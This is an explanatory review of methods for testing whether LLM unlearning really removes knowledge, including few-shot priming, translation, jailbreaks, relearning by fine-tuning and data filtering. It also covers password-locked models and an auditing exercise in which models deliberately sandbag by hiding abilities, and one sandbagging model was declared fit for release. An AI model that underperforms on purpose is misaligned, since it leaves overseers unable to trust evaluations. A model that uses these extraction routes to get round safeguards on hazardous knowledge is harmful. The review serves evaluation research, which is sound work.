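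The much higher rates for the larger models are harder to explain this way. Individual replies can also reveal more than the totals. Asked to continue a passage about the balls used in Quidditch, the unlearned Llama 2 7B wrongly called all four of them "Quaffles". Still, the word is an unlikely guess, and it appeared in neither the question nor the target phrase.

### Emphasising words already in the question

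A simpler method avoids adding names at all. Zhang, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Dilemma of Unlearning for Large Language Models*, looked for the words in each question that had helped the original model answer correctly. They removed one word at a time and measured how much the answer's probability changed:

$$C(x_i, y) = \log P(y \mid x) - \log P(y \mid x \text{ without } x_i)$$

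Here $x$ is the question, $x_i$ is one of its words, and $y$ is the answer. The logarithms are averaged over the answer's tokens. A large positive value means the word helped. They then gave the unlearned model the same question with a short instruction to focus on some of these key words.

Zhang and colleagues tested six unlearning methods, not including Eldan and Russinovich's, on material that included the Harry Potter books. On questions about the books, adding emphasis to the question recovered an average of 31% of the answers that had disappeared, while sampling several replies to the unchanged question recovered 15%. When the unlearned models still answered correctly, they relied on much the same words in the question as the original model in 50% of cases, compared with 28% when they failed. Unlearning seems to have worked partly by weakening the link between the question's wording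 and an answer still in the weights.

The instruction did not give the answer away. For example, one question asks what type of blood Hagrid pointed out on the ground, and repeating "Hagrid" or "blood" doesn't supply the answer, "unicorn". But the researchers needed the original model and its correct answers to choose the words to repeat, so a tester with only the unlearned model couldn't reproduce the procedure exactly.

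They also tried different subsets of the key words, which gave the model several chances at each question, since five key words have 31 possible subsets. The extra chances matter more for the four-option WMDP questions, on which emphasis recovered 54%, than for an open question about unicorn blood. The results for the books also seem to rest on only a few dozen forgotten questions per method, since the percentages fit totals of about 20 to 40. Emphasising randomly chosen words from the same questions, in the same number of attempts, would show how much of the recovery comes from the key words and how much from the extra attempts.

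## Five unrelated questions before a hazardous-knowledge question

Doshi and Stickland put five answered questions on a subject such as law or mathematics before a question on biology or cybersecurity. Using examples from other subjects avoided the risk of giving answers away, which weakened the test with the Harry Potter summary.

They tested two open chat models, Zephyr 7B and Llama 3 8B Instruct, after unlearning with two methods, LLMU and RMU. The methods interfere with a model at different points, which may explain why the examples worked better against one than the other.

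### How LLMU and RMU work

Yao, Xu and Liu (2023), in *Large Language Model Unlearning*, introduced LLMU. It runs ordinary training in reverse on the text to forget, a technique known as gradient ascent. A second term keeps the model's predictions on other text close to what they were. In the form that Doshi and Stickland used, the training minimises

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{LLMU}} = \mathbb{E}_{\text{forget}}\big[\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big] + \lambda\, \mathbb{E}_{\text{retain}}\big[\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{original}} \,\|\, \pi_\theta)\big]$$

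where $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability of text $y$ after text $x$, KL measures how far the new predictions are from the original ones, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two aims. The full method also trains the model to give unrelated answers to unwanted questions. Doshi and Stickland left that part out because their texts were not in question-and-answer form, and they say that including it might have improved the unlearning.

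LLMU needs no examples of good answers, so Yao and colleagues count nonsense or a blank as success. After about 1,000 batches of gradient ascent, one of their models answered harmful questions with only blank spaces. They also warn that a model can learn to react to the format of a prompt instead of its subject.

RMU comes from Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, the paper that also introduced the WMDP questions. It changes the model's activations, the lists of numbers that each layer computes while the model reads:

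$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{RMU}} = \mathbb{E}_{\text{forget}}\big[\lVert h_\theta(x) - c\,u \rVert^2\big] + \alpha\, \mathbb{E}_{\text{retain}}\big[\lVert h_\theta(x) - h_{\text{original}}(x) \rVert^2\big]$$

Here $h_\theta(x)$ is the activation at one chosen layer, $u$ is a random direction, and $c$ and $\alpha$ are constants. According to *Unlearning via RMU is mostly shallow*, the random direction stays the same throughout training. Training therefore pushes the model towards the same meaningless state for any text on the forbidden subject, while the second term protects other subjects. Dang, Pham and colleagues show mathematically in *On Effects of Steering Latent Representation for Large Language Model Unlearning* that this makes the model less confident about its next token. That may be why RMU models often fail to produce an answer letter.

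### The test

In one experiment, Doshi and Stickland used Wikipedia articles to try to remove all knowledge of biology. They tested the result on ten biology and medicine subjects from MMLU, a public set of multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects. In another experiment, they used the texts supplied with WMDP and tested the result on its biology and cybersecurity questions.

Doshi and Stickland trained each model until they found a saved version that scored below 20% on the unlearning test but kept reasonable general abilities. (For Zephyr with RMU on WMDP, they used Li and colleagues' published model.) Guessing scores 25%, so a model could hardly score below 20% without leaving many questions unanswered. Because they chose versions for their low scores on one prompt, some other prompt will probably score higher. They say that scores varied widely between saved versions from the same training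 run.

The five examples always came from a single MMLU subject, and they tried 17 subjects. They also tried 25 ways of rewording the question, including translation into 11 languages, rewriting it as a poem and adding filler text. For each model and test, they report only the prompt with the highest score. Five-shot prompting won in five of the 12 comparisons:

| Model, method and test | Subject of the examples | Score | Share answered | Accuracy on answered questions |
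|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, LLMU, biology | College chemistry | 11.7% → 39.6% | 20% → 62% | 57.2% → 64.3% |
| Zephyr, LLMU, biology | High school physics | 7.4% → 25.9% | 16% → 48% | 47.2% → 53.5% |
| Llama, RMU, biology | Jurisprudence | 13.6% → 37.6% | 40% → 89% | 34.2% → 42.4% |
| Zephyr, RMU, WMDP cybersecurity | Professional law | 10.6% → 24.1% | 27% → 65% | 39.8% → 37.3% |
| Llama, RMU, WMDP biology | Elementary mathematics | 10.8% → 21.3% | 36% → 70% | 29.6% → 30.4% |

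Doshi and Stickland give the scores and the accuracy on answered questions. Dividing the score by the accuracy gives the share of questions answered, since $s = r \times a$. This share is approximate for the broad biology test, where the score is an average over subjects.

### Whether the new answers were right

Most of the improvement came from models answering more questions. For Llama with LLMU on biology, the score rose 3.4-fold. The share of questions answered tripled, while accuracy on answered questions rose by only about an eighth. Even without examples, that accuracy was 57%, so the model was already showing knowledge of biology.

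Whether the gain reflects recall depends on the accuracy of the newly answered questions, which is

$$a_{\text{new}} = \frac{s_1 - s_0}{r_1 - r_0}$$

where the subscripts 0 and 1 mean without and with examples. The formula assumes that the model still gives the same answers to the questions it answered before.

| Model, method and test | Accuracy on newly answered questions | Score before unlearning |
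|---|---|---|
| Llama, LLMU, biology | 68% | 69.6% |
| Zephyr, LLMU, biology | 57% | 64.6% |
| Llama, RMU, biology | 49% | 69.6% |
| Zephyr, RMU, WMDP cybersecurity | 36% | 42.0% |
| Llama, RMU, WMDP biology | 31% | 71.0% |

The LLMU results are good evidence of suppressed knowledge. Five chemistry questions led Llama to answer about 40% more of the biology test, and it got those answers right almost as often as the original model would have. Of the subjects that worked best, chemistry is the closest to biology, but five questions could supply very few of the facts tested.

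The result for Llama with RMU on WMDP biology is very different. WMDP has 1,273 biology questions, according to *ICCU* (2026), so the examples led the model to answer about 430 more of them. It got about 134 of those right, and guessing would have given about 107. The difference is about three standard deviations, so the answers were probably not random. Doshi and Stickland reached the same conclusion with a statistical test on accuracy on the questions the model answered. But a model that always chose the longest option would do far better than Llama's 30%, so beating chance here is weak evidence of recall.

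So the examples recovered very little biology from this model, although fine-tuning on ordinary web text later restored nearly all of its score. This may be because the biology question still pushes the model's activations towards the meaningless state, as RMU was designed to do, even if the mathematics questions show the model that it should reply with a letter.

### Large percentages from a low starting point

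Doshi and Stickland report that simple prompts raised scores by up to 1,750%. The largest gain was on cybersecurity questions for Llama unlearned with LLMU, where translating the questions into Farsi raised the score from 1.0% to 17.8%, which is still below chance. A program that always answered "B" would score about 25%, a gain of about 2,400% by the same calculation.

The paper's abstract attributes a more than ten-fold increase to "5-shot prompting or rephrasing". Both increases of that size came from translation. The largest increase from five-shot prompting was 250%, when Zephyr's biology score rose from 7.4% to 25.9%.

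Percentages like these mostly reflect how few questions the model answered at the start. The accuracy of its answers is much better evidence of surviving knowledge than the 1,750% figure. In Farsi, Llama answered about 38% of the cybersecurity questions instead of 2%, and 46.8% of its answers were right, almost exactly the original model's accuracy in English.

Translation into Bengali had the opposite effect on Zephyr with LLMU. Its WMDP biology score rose from 18.5% to 25.4%, which the paper lists as a 37% improvement. The score rose because the model answered far more questions, although its accuracy on the questions it answered fell from 68.9% to 33.3%.

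One way to remove the problem is to give each unanswered question the quarter of a point that a guess would earn on average:

$$s' = s + 0.25\,(1 - r)$$

With this correction, Llama's biology score after LLMU rises from 32% to 49%, and Zephyr's from 28% to 39%. After RMU, Llama's score rises from 29% to 40% on broad biology but only from 27% to 29% on WMDP biology, and Zephyr's rises from 29% to 33% on cybersecurity. The gains range from 2 to 18 percentage points, and no starting score is below chance.

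The correction also explains an apparent conflict between two studies of the same published model, Zephyr with RMU. Doshi and Stickland measured 14.6% accuracy on WMDP biology and 10.6% on cybersecurity, whereas *Stress Testing Unlearning Algorithms* reports 31.7% and 30.4%. The later study always takes the letter from A to D with the highest probability under the model, so no question goes unanswered. Counting the earlier study's unanswered questions as 25% correct raises its scores to about 30% and 29%, close to the later ones.

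### Taking the best of 43 prompts

Doshi and Stickland had 43 prompts to choose from for each model, including the plain question. Reporting the highest of many scores overstates how well a typical prompt would do, because it favours lucky results.

Yauney and Mimno (2024), in *Stronger Random Baselines for In-Context Learning*, propose comparing the best of $t$ prompts with the best of $t$ random guessers. If a test has $n$ questions and $F(k)$ is the probability that one guesser gets at most $k$ right, the expected best score is

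$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=0}^{n} k\,\big[F(k)^t - F(k-1)^t\big]$$

On 100 two-option questions, one random guesser averages 50%, but the best of ten averages 57.5%. Yauney and Mimno ran 288 experiments in which they chose the best of up to 200 sets of examples. The best set beat ordinary chance in 255 of them, but in 56 of those it didn't beat the best random guesser.

Luck matters much less on a test as long as WMDP. With 1,273 four-option questions, the best score among 43 independent guessers would average just under 28%. Lucky guessing can't explain Llama's 39.6% on broad biology either, unless that test had very few questions.

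The larger problem is that prompts really differ in how many answers they draw out. Doshi and Stickland chose the best prompts by overall score, which favours prompts that produce more answers even if many are wrong, as with Bengali. The winning subjects, from physics to jurisprudence, have no obvious pattern, so a tester who picked one subject in advance should expect a smaller gain. The comparison is also uneven because each of the original models' scores comes from a single prompt.

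Taking the maximum makes sense if the question is whether any of these prompts can extract the knowledge. To estimate what unrelated examples usually do, a tester should report the average over all 17 subjects. A tester who wants the best subject can choose it using half of the questions and measure its score on the other half.

### Answered questions may be easier or harmless

Measuring accuracy only on answered questions also introduces a bias. Without examples, Zephyr with LLMU answered about 22% of the cybersecurity questions and got 64.2% of those right, while the original Zephyr answered nearly all of them and got 43.7% right. Unlearning can't have added to the model's knowledge of cybersecurity, so the questions it still answered were presumably easier than the rest.

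Some of them may also have tested knowledge that the model didn't need to forget. *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment* (2026) reviews 128 WMDP cybersecurity questions and classifies 20 as tests of harmless knowledge, such as which command compresses files. If a model guessed on the other 108 and got 58% of the harmless ones right, as the paper's original model did on the whole test, it would score about 30% overall. If it got all 20 right, it would score about 37%.

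That is almost exactly the accuracy of Zephyr with RMU on the questions it answered after five law examples. The comparison is rough, since the answered questions may include a different share of harmless ones. But even though 37.3% is well above chance, the result could come largely from knowledge that unlearning was not meant to remove.

A mismatch between the training texts and the test makes this more likely. *SHRED* (2026) checked whether any long word from each correct answer appeared in the texts that researchers use for unlearning WMDP. It found a match for 92.9% of biology questions but only 46.1% of cybersecurity questions, and many matches were coincidental. A model could forget everything in those texts and still answer some test questions using knowledge from other sources.

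Calculating accuracy on the newly answered questions reduces this bias but doesn't remove it, because the examples may restore answers to the next-easiest questions. The best comparison would be the original model's accuracy on the same questions. That requires results for each question, which Doshi and Stickland's summary scores don't provide.

### WMDP++ and other newer benchmarks

*Stress Testing Unlearning Algorithms* introduced a benchmark called WMDP++ in 2026. The benchmark forces a model to choose one of the four letters, so the score cannot rise merely because the model has started answering again. The paper tested RMU, ELM, NPO, SimNPO and OrthoGrad on Llama 3 8B and Zephyr 7B. ELM trains a model to respond as a novice in the subject would. NPO and SimNPO are gentler variants of gradient ascent, and OrthoGrad adjusts gradient ascent to interfere less with other knowledge.

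They put worked examples from school and college biology before WMDP biology questions. These are same-domain examples, unlike Doshi and Stickland's.

| Method | Llama, no examples | Llama, with examples | Zephyr, no examples | Zephyr, with examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 69.1% | 67.6% | 65.9% | 63.6% |
| RMU | 25.0% | 24.7% | 31.7% | 28.6% |
| ELM | 33.2% | 39.1% | 26.6% | 55.8% |
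| NPO | 29.5% | 26.5% | 25.3% | 24.7% |
| SimNPO | 26.1% | 24.7% | 45.6% | 26.7% |
| OrthoGrad | 27.4% | 24.8% | 30.7% | 28.8% |

Zephyr with ELM recovered 29 points. The model had to choose a letter in both conditions, so a lifted refusal cannot explain the gain. The same examples slightly lowered the original model's score, which also rules out a general benefit from examples. The result is stronger evidence of recall than any of the five-shot results from 2024, although measuring how much of the gain came from multiple-choice shortcuts would require testing a model never trained on the material.

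Examples closer to the forbidden material worked less well on this model. It scored 47.1% after harmless questions on neighbouring topics and 39.7% after other WMDP questions. As with the opening lines of Harry Potter, the forbidden material may trigger the suppression, which is a reason to start with less closely related examples. *RA$^2$* (2026) has a test that could check this by putting a hazardous question and its answer before a harmless question, for instance on abstract algebra, and scoring only the harmless answer. A drop in the score would show that hazardous text affects whatever comes after it.

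For most of the other models, the examples seem to have disrupted their ability to answer questions. Several methods gave exactly 24.67% or 24.74% with examples, the scores we would expect if the models chose the same letter every time. Many also scored exactly 25 out of 100 on harmless questions. Zephyr with RMU got 47% of those right without examples and only 25% or 26% with them. A model in this condition can't show what knowledge it has, so its low WMDP score is poor evidence that the knowledge is gone.

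The format of the examples may have contributed. In the sample prompt, the worked example has no lettered options and is answered in words, but the final question must be answered with a letter. Doshi and Stickland's examples used the same format as the test.

WMDP++ also adds 100 harmless "boundary" questions in each field, written by GPT-5.2 on topics close to the hazardous ones. The original models got 96% to 100% of them right. RMU lowered Zephyr's score on the biology boundary questions from 98% to 47%, but lowered its general MMLU score by only about one point. Low WMDP scores can therefore reflect damage to a model's knowledge of a whole field, which general tests barely detect.

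WMDP++ also reports a worst-case score, Max-JB, the highest accuracy under any of three jailbreaks. It distinguishes methods that score similarly on plain questions. On Llama, RMU's biology accuracy rose from 25.0% without an attack to 28.1% under the most effective jailbreak, while SimNPO's rose from 26.1% to 60.1%. That jailbreak uses access to the weights to search for text that makes the unlearned model's activations resemble the original model's, so it is much more powerful than a handful of examples.

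Max-JB can be lower than a model's highest score because it leaves out worked examples and the plain question. Zephyr with ELM scored 55.8% with worked examples and 54.1% with the best jailbreak. Zephyr with SimNPO scored 45.6% without any attack, but its Max-JB score is 41.4%. A low worst-case score can also result from a broken model. Llama with RMU stayed at 26.6% on cybersecurity, but its MMLU score had fallen from 60% to 23%.

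Another approach drops the answer options. Fan, Wang and colleagues (2027), in *Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope*, had 12 unlearned versions of Llama 3 8B Instruct write free-form answers to WMDP questions, and used a separate model to judge whether each reply contained the correct answer. Every prompt began with two examples of the answer format. These were part of the baseline rather than an attack, and were included to avoid mistaking badly formed replies for forgetting.

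The original model gave the correct answer in free text 70% of the time, compared with 38% after ELM, 16% after RMU and 2% after NPO. On multiple-choice questions, RMU and NPO had scored almost the same, at 27% and 28%. NPO's sample reply was a repeated meaningless string, so its lower free-text score doesn't necessarily mean that it removed more knowledge.

Gu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Unlearners Can Lie*, added "I don't know" as a fifth option. Models unlearned with gradient-ascent methods, the family that includes LLMU, chose the fifth option very often, even when the researchers replaced its text with "I like the weather in California". When the extra option appeared in a random position, the model unlearned with NPO chose "I don't know" 19% of the time and the California sentence 18%, both close to the 20% expected by chance. The models had been avoiding the first four positions,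 regardless of what the fifth option said.

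## When examples recover nothing and fine-tuning recovers almost everything

A model damaged by unlearning may be unable to output knowledge it still has, even when the prompt includes worked examples. In an extreme case, Xu, Yue and colleagues (*Unlearning Isn't Deletion*, 2026) made Yi-6B, an open model with 6 billion weights, unlearn a collection of texts until its score on them fell from 78.9% to zero. Five examples in the prompt raised the score to only 0.01%, but brief further training raised it to 78.2%.

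### Yi-6B after 100 rounds of gradient ascent

The texts were abstracts of scientific papers and code from GitHub. The researchers removed them in 100 successive rounds of plain gradient ascent, without the second term that LLMU uses to protect other text. They then tried several ways to get the score back:

| Attempt | Score on the forgotten texts | Internal distance from the original model |
|---|---|---|
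| None (original model) | 78.90% | 0 |
| None (unlearned model) | 0.00% | 31.66 |
| Storing the weights less precisely | 0.00% | 32.21 |
| Five examples from the forgotten texts | 0.01% | 30.83 |
| Rewording the input | 0.03% | 29.14 |
| A standard jailbreak text | 0.03% | 30.04 |
| Further training on the forgotten texts | 78.21% | 1.04 |

The last column shows how far the model's average activations are from the original model's, averaged over all layers. The five examples barely changed this distance.

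Xu and colleagues call the score "forget-set accuracy" and don't define it further. Since the material is continuous text, the score is presumably the share of next tokens that the model predicts correctly. If so, random guessing would score close to zero, but a model could predict many of the words in an abstract it has never read. The score would then reflect general skill with this kind of text as well as memory of these particular texts.

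That general skill had collapsed too. Xu and colleagues give fuller results for a slightly gentler version of the same unlearning, with a learning rate (the size of each training step) of 5 millionths instead of 6:

| Test | Original | Unlearned | After further training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forgotten texts | 78.9% | 9.1% | 80.0% |
| Retained texts | 65.5% | 6.2% | 64.9% |
| Common-sense questions | 73.1% | 19.6% | 70.2% |
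| School mathematics | 39.6% | 0.0% | 39.9% |

The common-sense questions have five options, so 19.6% is about what guessing would give. Three other models, unlearned at the same learning rate as the Yi-6B in the five-example test, scored below 3% on retained texts. The Yi-6B almost certainly could no longer predict ordinary text either, so the failure of the five examples doesn't show whether the abstracts were still in its weights.

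Xu and colleagues call forgetting catastrophic when a model's score on retained material collapses along with its score on forgotten material. They claim that prompts fail on models in this state, which is much narrower than claiming that examples can't recover unlearned knowledge.

### Whether the further training taught the answers

The training that restored the score used the forgotten texts, so the model probably relearned some of them. In two runs with a milder unlearning method, the score after further training reached 83.8%, five points above the original model's. Xu and colleagues suggest that unlearning followed by retraining improves the model's internal features, but a simpler explanation is that the model learned some of the texts just before the test.

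To find out how much depended on the training data, they repeated the recovery with other texts. The amounts in this table are percentages of the size of the forgotten collection:

| Amount of training text | Forgotten texts | Retained texts | Unrelated texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 67.28% | 0.05% | 0.02% |
| 30% | 75.77% | 11.24% | 6.48% |
| 60% | 77.13% | 45.24% | 38.83% |
| 100% | 79.20% | 75.86% | 65.66% |

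Fine-tuning on unrelated texts restored most of the score without supplying the tested material. The model also regained school mathematics, and brief fine-tuning on abstracts and code is unlikely to teach a model arithmetic word problems from scratch. The weights must have kept a great deal of knowledge that the unlearned model couldn't use.

It is less clear that they kept the forgotten texts themselves. Once a model can write English and code again, it will predict part of any abstract, even one it has never seen. Xu and colleagues didn't give the same training and test to a model that had never seen the texts, so we can't tell how much of the 65.66% is memory.

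Tests with invented facts give a cleaner answer. In *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026) took a version of Llama 2 7B that had learned facts about 200 fictitious authors and made it forget ten of the authors. They then tested whether further training would bring back those ten authors' full names, which a model could hardly guess. One set of training questions asked for other authors' names, in the same format as the test. Another asked about the forgotten authors' birthplaces, occupations and other details, and its text included the tested names.

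Training on questions about other authors restored more of the forgotten names than training on questions containing those names, under all three unlearning methods. After 50 steps of gradient ascent, the questions about other authors restored names within a few updates, while the questions containing the names recovered nothing even after many. Questions about other authors can't teach the model a name they never mention, so this is strong evidence of recall. It also suggests that matching the format of the test should take priority over matching its subject. The same name questions could be used as worked examples in a prompt to compare priming directly with training.

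Held-out questions, whose answers are not in the training data, can also show that fine-tuning has recovered little knowledge. *Unlearning That Lasts* (2025) trained an unlearned model on two of five forgotten topics and tested it on the other three. A score on the two training topics would have shown only that the model could learn. On the other three, it answered 3 of 60 questions correctly after 200 training steps, 8 after 600 and 9 after 1,000.

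*Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) also measures recovered knowledge by accuracy on held-out questions. It warns against comparing gains between models that start from different scores, the same problem that inflated the percentages for five-shot prompting.

### Password-locked models

A tester rarely knows for certain what is left in an unlearned model's weights. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) avoided this problem by hiding abilities on purpose. They trained models to do a task well when the prompt contained a password and to answer like a much weaker model otherwise. The score with the password shows what the model can do, so the researchers could measure how much of that ability each method recovered without the password.

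They say a model has an ability if some reasonable prompt brings it out, and a prompt is reasonable if it doesn't supply the ability itself. For example, a reasonable prompt could ask the model to translate French words as a professional would, but it couldn't include a French–English dictionary.

The main experiments covered programming, mathematics, explaining errors in code, and the multiple-choice questions of MMLU. The locked models had about 7 billion weights and dated from 2023 and 2024. On the three tasks with long answers, training on a single good demonstration often recovered most of the hidden performance, and 512 demonstrations did little better than four. The multiple-choice questions required a few hundred demonstrations, perhaps because a single letter contains much less information than a full solution and is easier to memorise.

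The multiple-choice model is the closest to a priming test. Its prompts always included one worked example with a correct answer, but the researchers trained it to answer badly when the password was missing. Without the password, its score stayed low despite the correct example, although the model certainly had the knowledge. This shows only that priming can fail. Greenblatt and colleagues made no special effort to protect their models against clever prompts, and they consider these models a poor test of prompting methods in general.

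Training on one group of subjects usually unlocked the others, even when each group had its own password. Training worked poorly when the subjects came from outside the locked set. Training on a weaker model's demonstrations also recovered less performance than training on correct ones, so a tester who has no good answers to train on may underestimate the model.

Abilities that a model learns to hide from the start may be harder to recover. In a small artificial task, models trained from scratch with a password needed two to four times as many demonstrations as models trained first and locked afterwards.

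### One correct demonstration in an auditing exercise

A larger test followed in December 2025, in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* by Taylor, Black and colleagues. Sandbagging means hiding an ability during a test. One team of researchers prepared five models, two of which had hidden abilities that a password would unlock. An opposing team had to work out which two, without knowing how the models were made.

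At first the auditors could prompt the models and inspect their internal states, but could not train the models. They tried worked examples and sixteen other prompts, including Bible verses and instructions to do badly. They judged only one of the five models correctly. One of the models with hidden abilities improved less under prompting than some ordinary models, and the auditors declared it the only one fit for release.

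The auditors were then allowed to train the models. For each task, they trained repeatedly on one correct solution written by a stronger model and kept the version with the highest score. This raised the first model above its password-unlocked score on every task they tried, and the auditors changed their minds about it. They ran out of time to train the second model on the computer-security puzzles, where it was hiding its ability. When the researchers did so after the exercise, a single demonstration restored the hidden ability and raised the model's score by 35 points.

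However, the training added far more than the hidden ability. The password raised the second model's score by only 13 points, from 28% to 41%, while the training raised it above the 56% scored by the unmodified Llama 3.3 70B.

Training also raised the scores of ordinary models with no suppressed knowledge, one of which gained 10 points on difficult science questions. At noughts and crosses, training took most models close to a perfect score, but it did so by supplying the answer: the opponent always played the same way, so a model could win by repeating the moves in the demonstration. Even when they could use training, the auditors judged only two of the five models correctly.

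A demonstration from another task was less reliable. It usually helped the model that hid its abilities on many tasks, but did almost nothing for the one that hid a single ability. Taylor and colleagues also caution that hidden abilities may be easier to recover from password-locked models than from a model that hides them for some other reason.

### Why training can work when examples don't

The model has to read examples with the same weights that unlearning altered, and if those weights can no longer carry information from one part of the prompt to another, even perfect examples are useless. Training changes the weights directly, and it pushes hardest where the model is most wrong. If the model gives the correct token a probability $p$, and $z$ is the raw score behind that probability, then

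$$\frac{\partial(-\log p)}{\partial z} = -(1-p)$$

The push on $z$ is almost at its maximum when the probability is one in a million, and a tenth as strong when the probability is 90%. A model that gradient ascent has driven to absurd predictions therefore gets a very strong correction from its first few training texts.

Xu and colleagues report that small changes to the weights, particularly near the output, can ruin a model's score while leaving most of its internal features intact. Further training easily undoes this damage. But with a learning rate of 3 × 10⁻⁵, the damage to Yi-6B spread so far that further training restored only 2.1% on the forgotten texts and 1.8% on the retained ones.

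Priming can also fail on a model that works well. The test question may trigger the suppression no matter what comes before it, as seems to happen with RMU. *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2025) notes that some unlearned models avoid the forgotten subject even when the prompt includes material about it. A model may also have learned to disregard examples, like the password-locked model on MMLU.

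Fine-tuning can miss knowledge as well. *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* (2025) compares two models that had unlearned the biology material in WMDP, one using multiple-choice questions and the other using full texts. The success of further training varied significantly depending on whether its format matched the one used for unlearning, even when the information was the same. A tester who doesn't know how the developer did the unlearning could easily choose the wrong format.

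### Checking that the examples still work

A positive control, a test that should succeed if the method works at all, can detect a broken model. The tester gives both the unlearned model and the original model the same number of examples as in the main test, in the same format, but on material the unlearned model was supposed to keep. If the examples help only the original model, the unlearned model has lost some of its ability to use examples, and its failure on the forgotten subject is not evidence that the knowledge is gone.

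The control should use questions that the model answers better with examples. A model that already gets 98% of capital cities right has almost no room to improve. Pan and colleagues' symbol task would work, since a model can't do it without examples. The list of Nobel laureates and birth years is closer to a priming test, because the model needs the examples to tell what is being asked but has to recall the year itself.

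One control subject isn't enough. In *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE*, Ataee and Triantafillou (2026) measure a model's perplexity on the forgotten material, on neighbouring material that it should have kept, and on general text. Perplexity rises as a model gets worse at predicting a text. On Llama 3.1 8B, RMU multiplied perplexity by roughly 10,000 on the forgotten material and roughly 100 on the neighbouring material, but left it unchanged on general text. Examples about music or capital cities would probably have worked normally on that model, so a tester who used only those as controls would have missed the damage to the neighbouring material. For the astronomy example, the controls should include some physics.

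If the experimenters had run such a control on Yi-6B, the model would very probably have failed it, and they could have set aside the five-example result. Zephyr with RMU effectively failed such a control in the WMDP++ tests, where worked examples made it worse at harmless questions.

Passing the control rules out only one explanation for a low score. The second model in the auditing exercise did about as well as the original Llama on the science questions and the coding test, and its ability was suppressed only on the security puzzles. Examples on other subjects could therefore have worked perfectly without revealing the suppressed ability.

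## Models never trained on the material, given sixteen examples

A positive control shows only whether examples still work on an unlearned model. Measuring how much they would raise the score of a model with nothing to recall requires a model that never learned the material. O'Brien and colleagues trained several such models and gave them 16 worked examples before questions from the biology part of WMDP.

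### Filtering the training data

The researchers trained each model from scratch on 550 billion tokens, and each had 6.9 billion weights. They used the full dataset for one model and removed text related to biological threats for the others. EleutherAI's *deep-ignorance-unfiltered*, the page for the published unfiltered model, describes the training as otherwise identical. Differences in score should therefore come from the missing text or from chance variation between training runs.

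To build the filter, the researchers had Llama 3.3 70B extract technical terms from about 15,000 papers on the unwanted subject. After a second check, they kept 6,178 terms. The strict filter dropped any document that contained at least two of them. This removed about 8% of documents in the main stage of training and 9% in a shorter final stage. A milder filter passed the flagged documents to a small classifier, which restored many of them. The researchers tried all four combinations of the two filters across the two stages.

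Later training can only hide knowledge that a model has, so these models come close to a true case of absent knowledge. How close they come depends on what the filter missed. The list of terms caught about 98% of the unwanted documents in two labelled test sets, but these contained mostly scientific papers and rewritten versions of them. The second set included only web pages that the list had already flagged, so the 98% figure is weak evidence of how well the list works on ordinary web text. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) notes that unwanted text often appears in otherwise harmless documents, and that early language models sometimes picked up knowledge that seemed to be missing from their training data. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) also lists filtering errors among the difficulties of the approach.

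### Circuit breaking

For comparison, O'Brien and colleagues applied circuit breaking to the unfiltered model. This method trains a model to scramble its own processing of a subject. It adds small sets of weights at several layers, six in this case. On text about the forbidden subject, training pushes the new activations $h_{\text{new}}$ to be at right angles to the original ones, which means bringing

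$$\frac{h_{\text{new}} \cdot h_{\text{original}}}{\lVert h_{\text{new}} \rVert\, \lVert h_{\text{original}} \rVert}$$

down to zero. On other text, training keeps the activations as they were. A second version adds latent adversarial training, in which the researchers disturb the model's activations to bring out the forbidden material and train the model to resist.

The circuit-broken models had learned the biology before it was suppressed. Fine-tuning them on Wikipedia articles, with no special biology material, quickly undid the suppression. The same fine-tuning did not raise the filtered models' scores.

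### Two question sets that are harder to guess

Always choosing the longest option scores 46% on the original WMDP biology test. O'Brien and colleagues gave three larger models the answer options without the questions, and the models scored 55%, 51% and 50%. The researchers then removed the 405 questions that all three had got right, which left 868 of the original 1,273.

The removed questions were much easier for models without the knowledge. Two filtered models scored 49% and 57% on them, compared with 35% and 34% on the rest.

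Some guessable questions remain, because a question was removed only if all three models guessed it. After the 405 removed questions are subtracted from each model's correct answers, the three would still score 34%, 29% and 27% on the remaining questions from the options alone. Another model might do better, since the researchers chose which questions to remove based on what these three got right.

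The second question set hides the options. For the question about Titan, the researchers would calculate how likely the model is to continue with "Mars", "Jupiter", "Saturn" or "Neptune", and count the most likely one as its answer. Each answer $a$ to a question $q$ gets the score

$$\frac{1}{|a|}\sum_t \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid q, a_{<t})$$

where $|a|$ is the answer's length. Dividing by the length stops long answers from losing merely because they contain more words. The model can't compare the options or look for the odd one out. This set has 1,076 questions, because 197 make no sense without visible options, such as those with "Both A and C" as an answer.

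### Scores without examples

The model page gives these scores:

| Model | Options visible | Options hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 42.97% | 36.34% |
| Filtered (four versions) | 33.99–36.75% | 24.44–26.77% |
| Unfiltered, circuit breaking | 29.49% | 29.09% |
| Unfiltered, circuit breaking and adversarial training | 27.42% | 24.44% |
| Filtered, circuit breaking (two versions) | 25.00–25.46% | 26.12–26.77% |
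| Filtered, circuit breaking and adversarial training (two versions) | 27.76–29.95% | 23.88–23.98% |

The filtered models scored at about the 25% chance level when the answer options were hidden, and 9 to 12 points above chance when they were visible. So much of that improvement probably comes from comparing the options and from general knowledge of biology.

Training on the text that the filter removed raised the unfiltered model's score by only 6 to 9 points with the answer options visible, and by 10 to 12 with them hidden. The models are weak by current standards because the researchers stopped training once the unfiltered one passed 50% on the original questions. This leaves little room to detect recall. The standard error of a single score on 868 questions is about 1.6 points.

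With the options visible, both circuit-broken versions of the unfiltered model scored below the filtered models. Anyone who compared only these scores would conclude that a model trained on the material knew less about it than models that had hardly seen it.

### The effect of sixteen examples

O'Brien and colleagues preceded each test question with 16 answered questions from the same domain that were not in the test. They ran the test three times and published the averages in a bar chart without exact values. The unfiltered model scored highest, followed by the filtered models and then the circuit-broken ones. The examples helped the filtered models less when the answer options were hidden.

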